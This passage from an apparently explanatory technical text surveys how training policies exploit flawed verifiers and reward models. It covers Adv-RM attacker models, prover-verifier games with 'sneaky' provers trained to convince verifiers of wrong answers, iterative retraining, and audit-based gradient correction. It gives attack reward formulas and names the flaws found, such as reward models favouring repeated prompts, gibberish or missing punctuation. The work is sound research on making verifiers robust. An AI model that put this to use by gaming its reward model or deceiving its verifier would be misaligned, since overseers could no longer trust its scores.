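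Different scorers probably share fewer errors than copies of one network. But both of these scorers missed many distortions in the test by Hong and colleagues, so the uncertainty for an image with such a distortion may never be high enough to trigger the penalty.

### Searching for bad outputs that score well

Engineers can search for a verifier's errors before a policy exploits them, then retrain the verifier on what they find. Bukharin and colleagues automated this for reward models with Adv-RM. They train a separate language model, the attacker, to write responses that the target reward model scores very high and a second reward model scores very low.

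If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂

provided that R₁ is above the average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. Both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is about 10. A response with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −2 therefore earns 21, while one that both models score at 2 earns −18. With a smaller λ, the attacker might settle for excellent responses that the models merely disagreed about how much to praise. In an ablation, weighting the two scores equally cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

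The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges saw pairs of responses in which the reward model had scored the attacker's response higher. An attack counted as successful if the judges preferred the other response. The attacks succeeded in 100% of pairs for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% for another with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts despite gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to responses without punctuation.

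To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with an ordinary response that scored above average, and label the ordinary response as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

Policies trained on repaired reward models with 8 billion parameters kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. In the experiments with a simulated true reward, repair improved the policy's best result only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Accuracy on a standard benchmark for reward models rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark score would have given almost no indication of this benefit.

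Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. The procedure also used three times as much compute as ordinary training.

Attacks found on one verifier may not help to repair another. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other reward models, and attacks on each Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. The method partly explains this. Attacks on the other two models used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the second model, and the attacker was rewarded for finding responses that this second model scored low.

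Adv-RM needs no new human labels because it relies on the second model to identify bad responses. This reliance is also its main weakness. If both models overrate a response, the attacker isn't rewarded for producing it, so the error stays. If the second model wrongly gives a good response a low score, retraining makes the target underrate it too.

### What the order of play changes

Bukharin and colleagues stop attacking the reward model after a few rounds, then keep it fixed while they train the policy. One can also treat the verifier and the policy as opponents in a game and work out what each would do if it anticipated the other. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a game in which a *prover* sends the verifier a message about a yes-or-no problem. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover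 earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, right or wrong.

In one of Anil and colleagues' tasks, the verifier must decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks at that part of the picture. If the verifier says yes only when it sees a blue plus sign there, the prover can convince it exactly when the picture contains one. They want this outcome and ask which versions of the game lead to it.

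If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, it does best by revealing nothing about the correct answer. Its penalty is −log of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes", and messages that help the verifier tell the two cases apart lower that probability when the correct answer is "no". If both answers are equally common, useless messages keep the probability at 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.69. Messages that let the verifier assign 0.9 to true cases and 0.1 to false ones raise the average penalty to 1.20.

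If the verifier commits to a rule first, and the prover will then exploit any weakness in it, the verifier has an incentive to choose a rule without weaknesses. The prover can then do no better than to send real evidence when it exists. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this version has the desired property, provided that such a rule exists and the verifier chooses it before seeing the particular problem. If both players choose at once, the game can also settle into an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no incentive to send useful ones.

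In ordinary training on a frozen verifier, the verifier also moves first. This usually fails because the engineers fitted the verifier to old data without considering how a policy would respond. Once the policy finds an error, it can exploit it for the rest of training because the verifier doesn't change. But Anil and colleagues report that verifiers trained in the game withstood messages optimised directly to convince them, even when frozen, while verifiers trained with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

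### Later verifiers took longer to exploit

Large language models cannot compute an opponent's best response exactly, so in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train the two players alternately. The prover writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller language model acts as the verifier. In each round, they train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, then train a new prover against that verifier.

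The prover is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky one should convince it with incorrect solutions. If the verifier scores a solution above the batch average, the prover's reward is that score when the solution's correctness fits the role, and the negative of that score when it doesn't. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, so the prover cannot earn a positive reward without being convincing.

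As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training before its wrong solutions were as convincing as correct ones. This might have been partly because the helpful and sneaky provers shared one network. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also attacked each verifier with provers trained only to deceive, using three rewards and up to 8,000 training steps. For verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget, no attack succeeded after the first round. For verifiers with a thousandth of it, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until late in the five rounds.

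The method failed at both ends of the size range. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's budget. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds of training, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have changed either result.

The prover's reward also mattered. In one variant, the prover earned the verifier's score only if the solution's correctness matched the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), and received a fixed penalty otherwise. With this reward, the time needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers adopted different styles. If so, the verifier could learn to tell them apart by style, without learning to spot wrong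 solutions.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, although people found its solutions easier to check. Resisting 8,000 steps of attack is good evidence of progress, but a longer or different attack might still succeed.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

The engineers can get some of the benefit of a sneaky prover without using one, by labelling what the policy produces and refitting the verifier. In the arm's-reach example, the true margin is 1 − a² and the verifier estimates it as 1 − a² + 0.1a⁴. Suppose the policy reaches a = 4, and the engineers measure the true margin there as −15. If the verifier has the form 1 − a² + ca⁴, only c = 0 fits the new measurement, so refitting to that one measurement removes the whole error. Another thousand measurements between −1.5 and 1.5 would be much less informative about the margin at a =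 4, at least if they were noisy.

A yes-or-no check gives less information. If it rejects a = 4, the engineers know only that c must be below 15/256, or about 0.059. If they lower c just enough to reject 4, the verifier still accepts everything beyond it. The policy may then move to 6, and rejecting that requires c to be below 0.027. Each round pushes the exploitable region further away without eliminating it.

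Kirchner and colleagues tested a version of this loop. They trained the prover only to maximise the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then added labelled solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to reach that point. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds to withstand 8,000 steps. But verifiers became more resistant to the other two kinds of attack only in some cases, so a verifier can learn to withstand one kind of search without becoming generally reliable.

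Exploitation also became less severe when Wolf and colleagues trained reward models iteratively over four rounds. Neither experiment shows that the retraining can eventually stop. A stronger policy may produce errors that no earlier policy produced, and the verifier then needs new labels. It is hard to predict how soon this will happen, since a larger policy did not exploit its reward model any sooner than a smaller one in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

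### Correcting the policy with audits

Engineers can also leave the verifier unchanged and use true verdicts to correct each update of the policy. Moya and colleagues call their version *projected audit correction*. Let g be the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and h the gradient of the probability that an output is wrong and the verifier accepts it. Ordinary training follows g. Engineers can estimate h from audits, and the simplest correction subtracts a multiple of this estimate from g.

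Subtracting h can also make correct outputs rarer, because the same parameters affect both errors and correct outputs. Suppose g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 0.3). The verifier accepts every correct output, so the gradient for correct outputs is g − h = (0.5, −0.3). Subtracting h lowers the rate at which errors grow by 0.34, but it also lowers the rate for correct outputs by 0.16.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that lies along g. In the example, this leaves (0, 0.3). A correction of −(0, 0.3) does not change the growth of acceptance, so correct outputs gain whatever probability errors lose. The growth rate falls by 0.09 for errors and rises by 0.09 for correct outputs.

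The correction also has to be strong enough. Without it, errors in the example grow at a rate of g · h = 0.5. If the engineers multiply the correction by λ, the rate becomes 0.5 − 0.09λ, so errors become rarer only if λ is above about 5.6. In general, Moya and colleagues prove that errors fall and correct outputs rise if

λ‖h⊥‖² > g · h

where h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. If h points in exactly the same direction as g, then h⊥ is zero and no value of λ is large enough. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error that the policy might produce.

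The engineers do not always need to audit every accepted output. If they audit each one with a probability of one in four and count each error they find four times, their estimate of h is right on average. But in simulations where the audits always covered the same small set of outputs, errors outside that set remained common.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training left only 2.2% of answers correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with audits, averaged over five runs.

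| Accepted answers audited | Projected correction | Without projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| Half | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| A quarter | 95.2 | 96.1 |

With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to prevent an almost complete collapse. This required 72 true verdicts per run on average, compared with 293 when every accepted answer was audited. Each run produced only 320 answers.

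The projection did not improve the final result, but it did speed up learning. After five rounds of full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct with the projection and 65.6% without it. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the audits. This makes sense because g − h is the gradient of correctness, so subtracting h once amounts to training on an estimate of the true reward.

The task was also unusually favourable to auditing. Well over half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so even a few audits would find errors. If only one accepted output in a thousand were wrong, 72 random audits would miss every error 93% of the time, and the estimate of h would then be zero. The correction would not start to work until errors had become common enough for the audits to find.

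### How many true checks does each remedy need?

The table counts true checks beyond those used for the verifier's original data.

| Remedy | Further true checks |
|---|---|
| Conservative model | None in training, but 128 to find the best of 128 designs |
| Ensemble or disagreement penalty | None |
| Adversarial training with a second reward model | None, because the second model replaces the true check |
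| Retraining on the policy's outputs | One for each output added to the verifier's data |
| Game with helpful and sneaky provers | One for each solution in the prover's training, plus those for the verifier's data |
| Audit correction | 72 to 293 for every 320 outputs |

The game takes the most computation for a problem like the arm's. Kirchner and colleagues could label solutions with very little computation because a program compared each final answer with a known one. If the arm's engineers ran 8,000 steps with 64 motions each, one round would need 512,000 simulations, which would take 18 days on a hundred computers. If they had to run that many simulations, they might as well train on the true check directly and use the verifier only after training.

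Audit correction would also take a lot of computing time if longer runs needed the same share of audits. At 72 audits per 320 outputs, a run with a million motions would need 225,000 simulations, which would take a hundred computers about eight days. A long run may need a smaller share, but Moya and colleagues did not test this. Ten rounds of retraining with 2,000 labelled motions each would need 20,000 simulations, which would take the same computers about 17 hours.

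A cheaper option might be to run an adversarial search and apply the true check to what it finds. Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model because human labels are costly. The arm's engineers could instead search for motions that the verifier scores highly, simulate 1,000 of them in 50 minutes on a hundred computers, and retrain the verifier on the results. Because the search would not need a second verifier, it could also find errors that a whole ensemble shares. The policy could still reach errors that the search missed.
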